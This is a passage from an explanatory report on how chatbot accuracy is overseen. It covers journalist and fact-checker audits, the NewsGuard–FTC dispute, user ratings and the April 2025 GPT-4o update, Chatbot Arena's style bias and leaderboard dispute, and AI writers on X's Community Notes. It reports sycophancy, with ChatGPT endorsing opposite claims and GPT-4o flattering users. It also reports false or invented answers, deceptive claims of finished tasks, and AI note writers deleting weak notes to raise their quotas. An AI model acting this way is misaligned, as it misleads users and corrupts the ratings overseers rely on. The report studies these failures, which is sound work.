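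The completeness score is a little harsh, because the physicians wrote their criteria for a conversation with a chatbot, and a search summary of fewer than 300 words has less room for caveats. The harmful claims are harder to excuse. Agnoli and colleagues also found that the cited pages supported only an estimated 56.7% of the statements that cited them. For example, one summary advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but this advice appeared in none of its sources. About 18% of summaries on the riskiest questions cited no source, compared with 6% on the least risky.

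Other auditors have written their own questions. The AI Democracy Projects relied on election officials to judge the answers in their January 2024 test. Later audits have covered far more questions than a few officials could judge, so auditors have had to find other judges.

The largest group of human judges came from public broadcasting. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about news and current affairs. They judged each answer on its accuracy, sources and context, and on whether it separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. A third of all answers had serious problems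 with sources, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented or outdated information.

Forum AI, a start-up, used software instead of human judges to grade answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 questions about politics, the economy, health and everyday matters. It published the results in May 2026. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other senior experts from both US parties first defined what a good answer looks like. Forum AI then adjusted its AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. About 30% of all answers had at least one factual error, with rates from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok.

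Forum AI calls these answers "expert-judged", but they were judged by software that disagrees with the experts 14% of the time. That much disagreement could easily distort ChatGPT's 9% error rate. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers, for example, about half of ChatGPT's recorded errors would actually be sound answers. Forum AI's figures therefore support the claim that ChatGPT made fewer mistakes than Grok more strongly than they support either model's exact error rate.

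NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested how AI products respond to propaganda. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, though Russia had shelled it. NPR's journalists assessed the answers using NewsGuard's fact-checks.

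NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* found that the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. NPR also compared them with ordinary search engines, a comparison that helps readers choose between the two but that few other audits have made. It counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

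*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by Full Fact, the UK's main fact-checking charity. Every day for ten weeks, the charity asked five AI assistants the same 22 questions. Its staff marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. Many answers were reliable, and no assistant repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated rules as current, or described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

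| Audit | Who judged the answers | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Democracy Projects, January 2024 | Panels including election officials | Voting in the US | Half inaccurate, by majority verdict |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | Journalists from 22 public broadcasters | News and current affairs | 45% with a significant issue, 20% with major accuracy problems |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | AI judges adjusted to match experts | 3,136 on news, politics and everyday subjects | About 30% with a factual error |
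| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | NPR's journalists, using NewsGuard's fact-checks | 30 on foreign propaganda | About three-quarters of false stories debunked |
| Full Fact, October 2026 | Fact-checkers and data scientists | 22, repeated daily for ten weeks | Mostly reliable, but sometimes outdated or inconsistent |

### Why the rates differ so much

The audits covered different questions, so they can't show that chatbots got worse, then better, between 2024 and 2026, though someone who read only the headlines could conclude this.

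NPR's questions were all based on false stories, and many were worded as if the story were true. Google objected that such queries are rare, which is a fair reason not to treat the result as the error rate for ordinary searches. The objection is weaker against the audit itself, because people who have just seen a false story are the most likely to ask about it. Full Fact included simple factual questions that most assistants should get right, so one would expect better results.

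The definition of a failure has an even larger effect. Forum AI's most quoted figure is that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% had a factual error, so the other 54% failed only because of political lean or sources. An answer could fail for citing a foreign state-controlled news outlet even if every sentence in it was true. Forum AI also counts small errors, such as a stock price that is off by a few dollars. The EBU and BBC asked their journalists about significant issues, but their headline rate also combines wrong facts with poor attribution.

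An assistant can fail to debunk a false story without repeating it, for instance by supplying some useful context, so NPR's result doesn't mean that chatbots spread propaganda a quarter of the time. Assistants can also decline to answer, as Google's Gemini often did when the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots before the UK election of July 2024. Declining would help a chatbot's score on a test that counts false statements but hurt it on one that counts helpful answers.

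Products from the same period, and even the same company, can behave differently. In NPR's test, Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Results also go out of date quickly. The EBU and BBC study appeared a year before Full Fact's, and companies replaced many of their models in between.

NewsGuard (2025) had reported in September that ten leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Comparing NPR's result with these figures can't show how much the chatbots changed, because the false stories, products and definition of failure also changed.

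Most audits ask each question once. If a chatbot gives the wrong answer one day in seven, a single test has an 86% chance of missing the error, and a test that catches it makes the error look permanent. Full Fact's ten weeks of daily questions would almost certainly find the error and show how often it occurs. Repetition can't make up for a narrow choice of subjects, though. Full Fact's test covers only 22 questions, even if it collects as many as 7,700 answers from five assistants.

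Testing a model with opposite wordings can also reveal what a single wording would miss. Forum AI tested chatbots with the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with both, a plain case of sycophancy. Grok took the right-wing side each time. Claude and Gemini discussed each statement without endorsing it. An auditor who used only the first statement would have found ChatGPT and Grok equally biased to the right.

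### What the auditors stand to gain

Public broadcasters have an interest in showing that assistants mishandle the news. They lose visitors if people read an assistant's summary instead of the original story, and they have disputes with AI companies. In June 2025, four months before the study appeared, the BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action over its use of BBC articles.

That interest affects some of their verdicts more than others. A journalist may be quick to call an assistant's failure to credit a broadcaster a serious problem, because broadcasters want AI companies to credit them. Whether an assistant named the wrong officeholder is much less open to interpretation. The 20% rate for major accuracy problems is therefore easier to trust than the 45% rate for significant issues of any kind. The number of broadcasters involved doesn't remove the bias, since they all share that interest.

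Forum AI sells evaluations, so it needs customers to believe that AI companies can't evaluate themselves. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, who formerly ran news partnerships at Meta, told Bloomberg that the companies were "essentially grading their own homework", according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. OpenAI's claims for ChatGPT for Clinicians illustrate her point. But alarming results are also good advertising for Forum AI. *EuroExec*'s conclusion that human experts are the best judges of business advice is likewise good advertising for the start-up its authors work for.

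Full Fact is a charity and doesn't sell assistants or compete with them for readers. It has published its questions and benchmark answers, so anyone who suspects bias can check for it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked to see Forum AI's underlying data. The request was reasonable, because without the answers and the verdicts on them, nobody can tell whether an auditor was strict or careless.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

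Governments can also pressure auditors. NewsGuard rates news websites, and advertisers use its ratings to decide which sites to avoid. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition law, demanded documents from the company for an investigation into whether advertisers had colluded in political boycotts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the FTC accuses NewsGuard of trying to suppress conservative speech.

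NewsGuard (2026) petitioned the FTC in January to cancel the demand, arguing that it was retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. The agency denied this. By then, its staff had narrowed the demand and told NewsGuard that it had already satisfied all but five items. The agency said that to prove retaliation, NewsGuard would have to show, among other things, that the FTC's actions would deter "a person of ordinary firmness".

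NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. Its lawyers at FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, argue that rating news sites is journalism and that the agency was using its powers against the company because it disliked the ratings. The FTC's case is about competition. If large advertising agencies agree to follow one blacklist, the sites on it can lose their income even if no individual advertiser has made a decision about them.

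In April the FTC settled a related case with three of the largest advertising agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. They agreed not to collude in using NewsGuard or similar firms to control where they buy ads, according to The Washington Times (2026). The FTC then told the court that it no longer needed to investigate NewsGuard. It also withdrew its demands for data from two other groups that track misinformation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026).

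By late April 2026 the investigation was over, but NewsGuard's lawsuit continued. NewsGuard told the court that the settlement had made its injury worse, presumably because agencies now have a reason to avoid its ratings. The judge refused to issue a temporary order against the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left the company free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed immediately, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

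The dispute is about ratings of news websites, which NPR's audit of chatbots didn't use. A reader who thinks NewsGuard is biased against conservatives can still check who shelled the monastery. Bias is more likely in the choice of stories. All 30 came from foreign governments, so the audit didn't test how chatbots handle false claims from American politicians, where an accusation of partisanship would carry more weight. NPR also published a result that was mostly favourable to the chatbots, which would be surprising from an auditor looking for a scandal.

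For other auditors, the time and money spent on the dispute may matter more than its outcome. Answering a federal demand for documents takes lawyers and months of work, even if the agency eventually withdraws it, so a small organisation that wants to test chatbots on abortion or immigration might reasonably choose a safer subject.

### What companies changed

NPR told the companies which questions their products had failed. Microsoft's search engine then stopped producing AI summaries for those questions. Google said it had already updated some of its responses, though it disputed the method. DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag bad answers and corrects them continuously. OpenAI pointed to its Model Spec, under which its models should rely on evidence from reliable sources. Of the four companies in Forum AI's audit, only Anthropic commented, and it announced no changes.

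Microsoft's response resembles Google's earlier one, which removed its summaries about liver tests only for the phrases an investigation had flagged. Both changes protect people who ask exactly the same question, but someone who asks about the monastery in different words may still get the false story.

An auditor could find out whether a company has fixed more than the published examples by telling it about only half of the failed questions and later retesting both halves. If only the disclosed half improved, the company probably patched individual answers. If both improved by about the same amount, it probably fixed a more general fault, or released a better model for unrelated reasons. Daily testing like Full Fact's would help to tell these explanations apart, because it records when each answer changed.

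## Users as overseers: ratings, error reports and public testing

Full Fact's daily test covers 22 questions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so its users see far more of its mistakes than any auditor could. They can rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The effect of these ratings on accuracy depends on which mistakes users recognise and how OpenAI uses the ratings.

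### From clicks to training and release decisions

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two uses for this feedback. One is training, where the model learns to raise a score that combines several "reward signals". These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's behaviour specification, and whether users like it.

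OpenAI also uses feedback when deciding whether to release a new version. It first gives the version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the current version. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how people use the product.

In training, a small change in the weight of one signal can change which behaviour pays. Suppose a voter wrongly believes that her undated Pennsylvania ballot is void. With invented numbers, say that the other signals together give 0.8 to an answer that corrects her and 0.6 to one that agrees with her, while the signal from users' thumbs gives 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of $w$, training favours the agreeable answer when

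$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w>0.8(1-w)+0.5w$$

which is true whenever $w$ is above one third. At a weight of 30% the model learns to correct people like her, and at 35% it learns to agree with them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

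OpenAI's standard tests had generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But some of the experienced model designers who talk to each OpenAI model before launch had said that its behaviour felt "slightly off". They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company therefore had to choose between the users' approval and the designers' vague doubts. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

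OpenAI completed the release on Friday. By Sunday, through monitoring that included user feedback, it had found a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later thanked everyone who had spoken up, but didn't separate the effect of their complaints from that of its own monitoring.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argued that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. The A/B test was a particularly weak check in this case because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval and then tested it partly by counting approval, so the test had the same blind spot as the training. The testers were judging the model by something other than approval. Still, a company that held back every update that made a tester uneasy might never release anything. OpenAI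 could have asked the uneasy testers for examples of what bothered them and checked how often the model did the same thing with other people.

Users may have approved of the model in the test and complained after launch because complaints can describe faults that a count of thumbs-ups doesn't record. Compliments that please users at first may also annoy them after repeated conversations. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

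Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and thought that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had made the problem worse in some cases. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, one of OpenAI's model designers blamed the standing instructions that the update launched with. OpenAI didn't report whether the update had made factual answers less accurate.

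### What OpenAI did about its promises

OpenAI promised to start testing for sycophancy before each release and to give more weight to hands-on testers' judgments. It would treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to publish known limitations with each update.

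OpenAI clearly kept the promise about testing. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI was now using A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as users' approval.

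These are the company's own measurements. If it used the same scoring method for training and testing, the model may partly have learned to give answers that score well, much as the earlier model had learned to give answers that users liked.

The promise to block launches is harder to verify, because OpenAI's discussion of sycophancy in GPT-5 didn't name a score that would have stopped the release. Outside specialists did get a larger role in one area, mental health. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, and that unsatisfactory responses had fallen by 65–80%.

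OpenAI also continued to use users' reactions in training. GPT-5 includes a "router", which decides whether a fast model or a slower, more careful one should answer. OpenAI trains the router on which answers users prefer, when they switch models, and measurements of whether the answers were correct.

### Public voting on anonymous models

Users can also judge models outside the companies' own products. The best-known site for this is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as an academic project. The company that runs it, formerly LMArena, is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that a reward model uses. On its scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

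The votes contain some information about accuracy. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits Arena's voters rewarded. Factual correctness helped an answer (strength 0.11), but structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) helped more, and confident statements (0.10) helped nearly as much. Answers that admitted uncertainty tended to lose. In a much smaller arena, described in *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 votes.

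Arena tries to correct for this. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the formula. In simplified form, the log-odds that model A beats model B are

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=(\beta_A-\beta_B)+\gamma\,\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}+\ldots$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $L$ is the length of its answer and $\gamma$ is the advantage that voters give to length. Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one. Further terms cover headings, bold text and lists. Because the calculation estimates strength and the effects of style together, a model that wins mainly when its answer is longer gets less credit for winning.

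Length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version that also corrected for emoji and positive tone. With those corrections, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 dropped.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a long answer may win because it is more complete, in which case the correction removes some credit for real quality. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied this problem using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Correcting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But comparisons with outside tests didn't show that the corrected ranking measured ability better, so Zilinskas and colleagues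 recommend publishing both rankings.

Even if a ranking were perfectly corrected for style, it would still measure what voters prefer, and a voter who doesn't know Arizona's signature deadline has little reason to prefer the correct answer.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

AI companies advertise high Arena scores, so they have a reason to tune their models to the site's voters. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues) accused the site of giving large companies unfair advantages. Meta had tested 27 private variants of its models before it released Llama 4, and companies could withhold disappointing scores. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received less than 30% combined. The site had also stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, although it listed only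 47 as retired. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller AI company with its own models on the site.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. LMArena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised a model's best score by as much as 100 points, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed variants would differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is also inconsistent about this simulation, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes came in.

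That estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance typically moves a score by about six points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average.

But companies test variants that differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of one Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap only slightly larger than the statistical uncertainty. LMArena responds that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This assumes that voters can tell which model is better. If they favour long and confident answers, then even if the votes are counted fairly, a company that tests 27 variants and keeps the favourite will tend to release a long-winded, confident one.

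In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena complained that Meta hadn't made it clear enough that its experimental Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the rules as of the end of April 2026, a year later.

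| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers may withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena gives them its results privately |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Several allowed, with no fixed number |
| Remove proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such requirement |
| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with more for new and leading ones |
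| List all removed models | Public list of retired models |

Arena also marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This corrects for lucky scores, but companies can still choose whichever variant voters like best.

Arena also sells model evaluations to companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). The paid service began in September 2025 and was soon earning about $30 million a year, according to The Next Web (2026). These payments don't show that Arena favours its customers. Outsiders can check some of its work because it has published its ranking code and part of its data, but they can't see the scores that companies withdraw.

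Small differences at the top of a ranking deserve little attention. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model. The researchers had searched for the most influential votes, and the two models, both versions of GPT-4, must have been almost tied, so the result gives little reason to doubt a wide lead.

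Arena no longer relies on votes alone. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in June 2026 it started ranking models on longer tasks using what happens during the work, such as whether users express disapproval or try again. In October it added an index of faults that include false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. These measures can also be flawed. One originally gave credit to models that fixed a mistake after a user corrected them, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed that measure in September.

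### Which errors users notice

Users can report only the errors they notice, and some are much easier to notice than others. A programmer finds out within seconds that a suggested command doesn't work. A voter who believes a chatbot and throws away an undated ballot may never learn that it would have counted.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations. Most were about recommendations, feelings or general questions, but 12 had answers with factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as slightly inexact numbers or invented books by real authors. In two cases the user preferred the answer with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, but it suggests why reports from people who know a subject deserve extra attention.

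A larger experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), found that people gave correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would outscore an incorrect one only about 55% of the time. People did care about accuracy, since their trust rose by 0.45 points when they learned that an answer was right and fell by 1.42 when they learned that it was wrong. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually record users' first impressions, before they can find out whether the answer is right. A company could learn more by asking again a week later, when the user has had time to find out, for example by posting a ballot or phoning a pharmacist.

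*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, while sceptical and digitally literate people did better. A company that gets most of its feedback from its most enthusiastic users may therefore be relying on the people who miss the most errors.

Users could catch more mistakes by opening the cited sources, but many don't intend to. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK survey by Ipsos in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in an answer. The survey was for a publishers' trade body, whose members lose money when people don't click. It asked only about media links, so it may miss people who would open an official website.

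Many people seem to be reassured by citations whether or not they support the claims. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes on answers from models with web search, and found that voters preferred answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, software then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. In a statistical model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had almost as large a coefficient, at 0.273. This is only a correlation, since voters may have liked answers with many citations for other reasons. But training a model on such votes would do little to teach it to cite pages that support its claims.

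### Who reports errors, and what happens next

The number of reports also depends on how many people read the answer. Suppose 2% of readers notice an error and 5% of those report it. An error that 10,000 English speakers read would produce ten reports on average. If 500 Spanish speakers read the same error, it would probably produce none. A company that fixes the most-reported errors first would neglect smaller groups of users, even if the model served them worse. The company could correct for this by comparing reports with the number of readers in each language, though rare errors would still go unreported.

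Companies can also look for errors without waiting for reports. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a model with web access to check answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. People who checked the same claims agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time, and OpenAI found that when they disagreed, the checking model tended to spot more errors than the people did. By this measure, the fast version of GPT-5 gave 44% fewer answers with a major factual error than GPT-4o did. Such checking can find mistakes that no user has noticed. It may still miss mistakes that are common on the web, such as Arizona's old deadline, which a report from a county official could correct.

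Officials have more reason to keep sending reports if they learn what happened to the last one. OpenAI did not describe a way for users to find this out in either of its accounts of the GPT-4o episode. Replies would also improve later reports. An official whose correction the company had rejected could send the court ruling, and a user who was mistaken would know not to report the same thing again.

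Public testing events recruit people to look for faults. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tested chatbots from several companies, and some challenges involved getting a model to state something false. As with NPR's questions about foreign propaganda, the share of attempts that succeed doesn't measure how often models make errors in ordinary use. The individual errors are more useful to developers, who can check them against a reliable source and add them to the tests for their next model.

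## Community Notes: volunteers who judge fact-checks written by people and by AI

When a user reports a chatbot's mistake, the company that runs the chatbot decides what to do about it. Volunteers have more say in Community Notes, a programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter). They write short fact-checks of other people's posts and rate one another's drafts. A note appears under a post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, with people writing all the notes. Since September 2025, AI systems have also written drafts, and the volunteers decide which of these the public sees.

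X says that notes don't represent its viewpoint and that its teams can't edit them. This is close to delegated power on Arnstein's ladder, although X still writes the rules for counting ratings. In February 2025, X's owner, Elon Musk, complained that governments and news organisations were gaming the programme and promised to "fix" it. Notes had recently contradicted claims that Ukraine's president was unpopular at home.

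### How bridging works

Raters can call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings in its records. It predicts that rater $u$ will give note $n$ a rating of

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The rater intercept $i_u$ is higher for people who like most notes. The rater factor $f_u$ places each person on a spectrum that the algorithm infers from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. In practice, negative values mostly belong to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones, as Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The note factor $f_n$ shows which end of the spectrum a note appeals to. Any approval these terms don't explain goes into the note intercept $i_n$, and the note appears if $i_n$ is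 above a threshold that X sets.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and they form two camps with factors of −1 and +1. Note A pleases 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second. The predictions match these ratings if

$$0.5+i_A-f_A=0.9 \qquad 0.5+i_A+f_A=0.1$$

so $i_A=0$ and $f_A=-0.4$. Note B pleases 65% of each camp, so $i_B=0.15$ and $f_B=0$.

| Note | First camp | Second camp | Approval if the first camp supplies 80% of raters | Note factor | Note intercept |
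|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.4 | 0 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.15 |

If the first camp is four times as large as the second, A wins an ordinary vote. Bridging still ranks B higher, because A is no more popular than one would expect from its politics.

The real calculation also pulls each note's intercept towards zero, and the pull doesn't get stronger as ratings arrive. In a simplified version, if a note's ratings average $d$ above what the other terms predict, then after $m$ ratings

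$$i_n=\frac{m\,d}{m+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull. With an invented $\lambda$ of 5, note B would score 0.075 after five ratings and 0.136 after fifty. This makes it hard for a few friends to publish a note by themselves, but it also holds back good notes that few people have rated. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear and five to be rejected, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok models.

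### The rules for AI writers

Outsiders can register an AI writer if they have an X account with a verified phone number and email address. The AI writer first has to pass a test on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must rate at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion then predicts, from past ratings, whether people will think each note addresses the post's claim without adding an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the 20th percentile of notes X has shown, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile.

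X leaves the raters to judge whether a note is true, which none of these checks establishes. Of the 65 accounts that had started the test, 32 went on to publish notes for rating.

After the test, a writer's daily limit depends mainly on its "hit rate", which is the number of notes raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by the total.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
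| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Human writers don't face this quota. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, raters approve 10.4% and reject 9.0%. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could write five notes a day. The limit drops to two a day if raters reject eight of the AI writer's last ten notes that got a verdict.

AI writers can delete their notes, and those with a good enough record can see ratings as they come in. A deleted note still counts in the total, but not as a rejection. Suppose raters approve 15 of a writer's 100 notes and reject 10, for a hit rate of 5%. If the writer had deleted those 10 before they were rejected, its hit rate would be 15% and its limit could eventually rise from 15 notes a day to 200. Deletion also spares volunteers from rating notes that have little chance of approval, which is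 the reason Miller and colleagues give for allowing it.

AI writers must choose from lists X sends them of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. The shortest list has about 430 posts a day, and the longest, which is open only to AI writers with a better record, has about 24,000. The median post is ten hours old when it joins the shortest list and three hours old when it joins the longest.

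### The company's own writer

The most productive AI writer is SpaceXAI's Community Writer, which has to pass the same test and keep to the same quotas as other AI writers. Miller and colleagues report that between 2 and 29 June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. It had nearly four times as many notes shown per rating as all other writers combined.

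Part of this efficiency comes from choosing posts and deleting notes. The Community Writer skips posts that seem unlikely to get an approved note, and it checks the ratings on its own notes every minute. It can delete a note after only three ratings if the note looks certain to fail, so its weak notes use up few ratings. An equally weak note from a human volunteer who watches the ratings less closely will use up more.

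Among posts with a shown note, 42% had only AI notes, 30% had only human notes and the rest had both. Miller and colleagues think people didn't add notes to the AI-only posts because they had seen the AI's note and found it helpful. It may also be that nobody with something to add saw those posts, or that people are losing interest in writing notes. The evidence on whether interest is falling is mixed. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that the number of people writing notes each month fell by 8.4% in 2025. But *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of the programme's public data by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that people wrote a roughly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026.

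AI notes have spread quickly. In November 2025, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes shown, according to Indicator, which described the people behind these bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But the Community Writer, which uses several accounts, wrote 52% of shown notes by itself in June, so the company probably wrote much of May's share too.

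The volunteers can still reject anything the Community Writer proposes. But X's claim that notes don't represent its viewpoint is less convincing now that Grok, a model from its own parent group, writes half of them. Sharing an author also makes errors correlated, because Grok can repeat a single mistake in thousands of drafts.

### Comparisons by outside researchers

Three studies by researchers outside the company compared how often AI and human notes appear.

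| Study | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | One AI writer and people, on the same set of posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |

AI notes did better than human notes in the two studies that covered all notes, but worse when people and AI wrote about the same posts. The choice of posts seems to explain much of this difference. People can write a note on any post, including obscure ones that hardly anyone will rate, whereas AI writers get posts that other users have already questioned. On the posts that Li and Bakker studied, human notes were twice as likely to appear as human notes in general.

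Li and Bakker at MIT ran their own AI writer, which used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was worth writing and, if so, to write it. They published 1,614 of its notes and compared them with 1,332 human ones, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale of 0 to 100, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes nearly ten points higher on average than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

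AI notes are shown less often than human notes, which Li and Bakker attribute to timing. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings, compared with 22 for an AI note, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons, a much smaller advantage than R Street Institute's figures suggest.

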